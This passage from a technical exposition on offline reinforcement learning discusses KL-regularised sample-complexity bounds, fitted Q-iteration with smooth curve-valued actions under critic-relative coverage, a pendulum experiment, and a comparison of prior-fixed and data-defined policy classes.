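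Hao and colleagues stress that these bounds apply only to the regularised return, so they do not contradict the known lower bound of order 1/ε² for plain reward. If the data policy, used as the reference, takes each optimal action with probability at least p, the plain loss is at most the regularised loss plus τH ln(1/p). Getting a plain loss of about ε therefore requires shrinking τ in proportion to ε, which turns H⁷SAC/(τε) into H⁸SAC · ln(1/p)/ε² and loses the fast 1/ε rate. If the coverage coefficients are similar, the leading term of the best version of pessimistic Q-learning is smaller than this by a factor of about H⁴A · ln(1/p).

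A heavier penalty does not help KLQ either. With H = 10, setting τ = 100 reduces its exponential factor to 3, but the regularised objective then hardly rewards departures from the reference policy. By Hoeffding's lemma, the reference policy is within 385/(8τ) ≈ 0.48 of the best regularised value, where returns go up to 10. A user who accepts a loss of 0.5 could therefore deploy the reference policy without looking at the data.

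### Smooth policies and critic-relative coverage

A penalty on the policy can serve a different purpose, which is to limit the questions that the learner puts to the fitted value function (the critic). In Lin and colleagues' version of fitted Q-iteration, each action is a whole curve, and the regression targets use the previous round's policy. After each regression, the learner clips the values to the possible range and updates the policy by maximising

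average over logged next states of f(s′, π(s′)) − λ‖π‖²

The norm ‖π‖ is large for policies with rough curves. The zero policy has norm 0 and clipped values lie between 0 and V, so an exact maximiser has ‖π‖² ≤ V/λ. With V = 20 and λ = 0.2, the norm is at most 10. The analysis assumes that the policies from every round lie in one ball of fixed radius, and it compares the learned policy with the best policy in that ball.

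Density ratios are no use here because random curves have no ordinary probability density. Lin and colleagues instead compare two sizes of the same error. Let h be the difference between a fitted critic and a well-behaved approximation of its regression target. Its logged error e is the root-mean-square of h over the logged pairs. Its policy error v is the root-mean-square, over logged next states, of the largest |h(s, π(s))| for any policy in the ball. Critic-relative coverage requires

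v ≤ constant · e^ϑ, with ϑ between 0 and 1.

The derivation uses two requirements on the critic's features. The logged actions must vary enough to reveal errors in the directions that matter, and smooth actions must not amplify errors in directions where the logged data reveal them only weakly. A policy penalty alone does not guarantee the second requirement for arbitrary features.

Their two-state example shows why ϑ can be below 1. A curve is a sum of components of increasing frequency j. The size of the j-th component is proportional to j^(−9/4) for a logged action, but can be as large as a multiple of j^(−2) for a smooth policy. A critic that is wrong only about component j then has e ≈ j^(−9/4) and v ≈ j^(−2), so v ≈ e^(8/9). The ratio v/e ≈ j^(1/4) grows without limit, so no constant C gives v ≤ Ce for all j. But v is tiny whenever the ratio is large. At j = 10,000, the ratio is about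 10 and v is about 10⁻⁸.

This condition deals with actions. For states, the theorem needs two more constants. One, which must be finite for every policy the algorithm might return, relates errors at the states that the policy visits to errors at the logged states. The other, C_B, limits how much one transition can amplify an error, and the theorem assumes γC_B < 1. With γ = 0.95, C_B must stay below 1.053. After M rounds, the learned policy falls short of the best feasible policy by at most

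a + constant · { (γC_B)ᴹ + ε_Q + ε_π }

Here a is the value lost by restricting the search to the smooth ball, ε_Q is the largest critic error in one round, and ε_π is the largest error in one policy update. The supplement also has a bound without the restriction on γC_B.

In the two-state example, a is 0 and the loss falls as n^(−2/9), so halving it takes about 23 times as much data. With neural networks that reduce each curve to learned scores, the rates are n^(−1/6) in the simplest case and n^(−1/14) in an extension to continuous states, where halving the loss takes about 16,000 times as much data.

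Lin and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum task in which the action is a torque curve over each decision interval. On the same 20 datasets, they trained one learner to choose smooth curves and another to choose constant torques. As the dataset size grew from 2,000 to 32,000 transitions, the mean normalised value rose from 0.587 to 0.702 for curves and from 0.531 to 0.560 for constant torques.

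The learned curves lay further from the nearest logged actions than fresh actions from the data policy did. Lin and colleagues then compared the mean squared difference between the last two rounds' critics at the learned actions with that at the logged pairs. The median ratio stayed near 1 at every sample size for the neural network, but rose with sample size for the other critic, kernel regression.

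A ratio near 1 for one critic difference is encouraging, but the theorem requires control over every difference and every policy in the ball. They present the test only as an illustration. They also chose the smoothness penalty using separate simulated trajectories, which a user with only a fixed log would not have.

### A class fixed in advance and a class set by the data

Lin and colleagues choose the norm and radius of their policy class before seeing the data, whereas Liu and colleagues define theirs from the log, using a density filter with threshold b. If the log has no data in a region that some smooth policy visits, Lin and colleagues' state condition can fail, and their theorem then gives no guarantee against any comparator. In the same situation the filter's bound stays finite, and the only effect is a smaller policy class.

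In the invented medical log, a doctor can reduce the worst-case coefficient from 1,000 to about 10 by removing the dangerous drug from the policy class in advance. The filter with b = 0.05 excludes the same drug using only the counts, and gives a coefficient of 20. The doctor's class gives the tighter bound but relies on knowledge that isn't in the log.

A fixed class can also include actions that are missing from the log. In Lin and colleagues' two-state example, the critic's features let it generalise from rough logged curves to smooth ones. That example has no equivalent of the density filter, because curves have no density to estimate.
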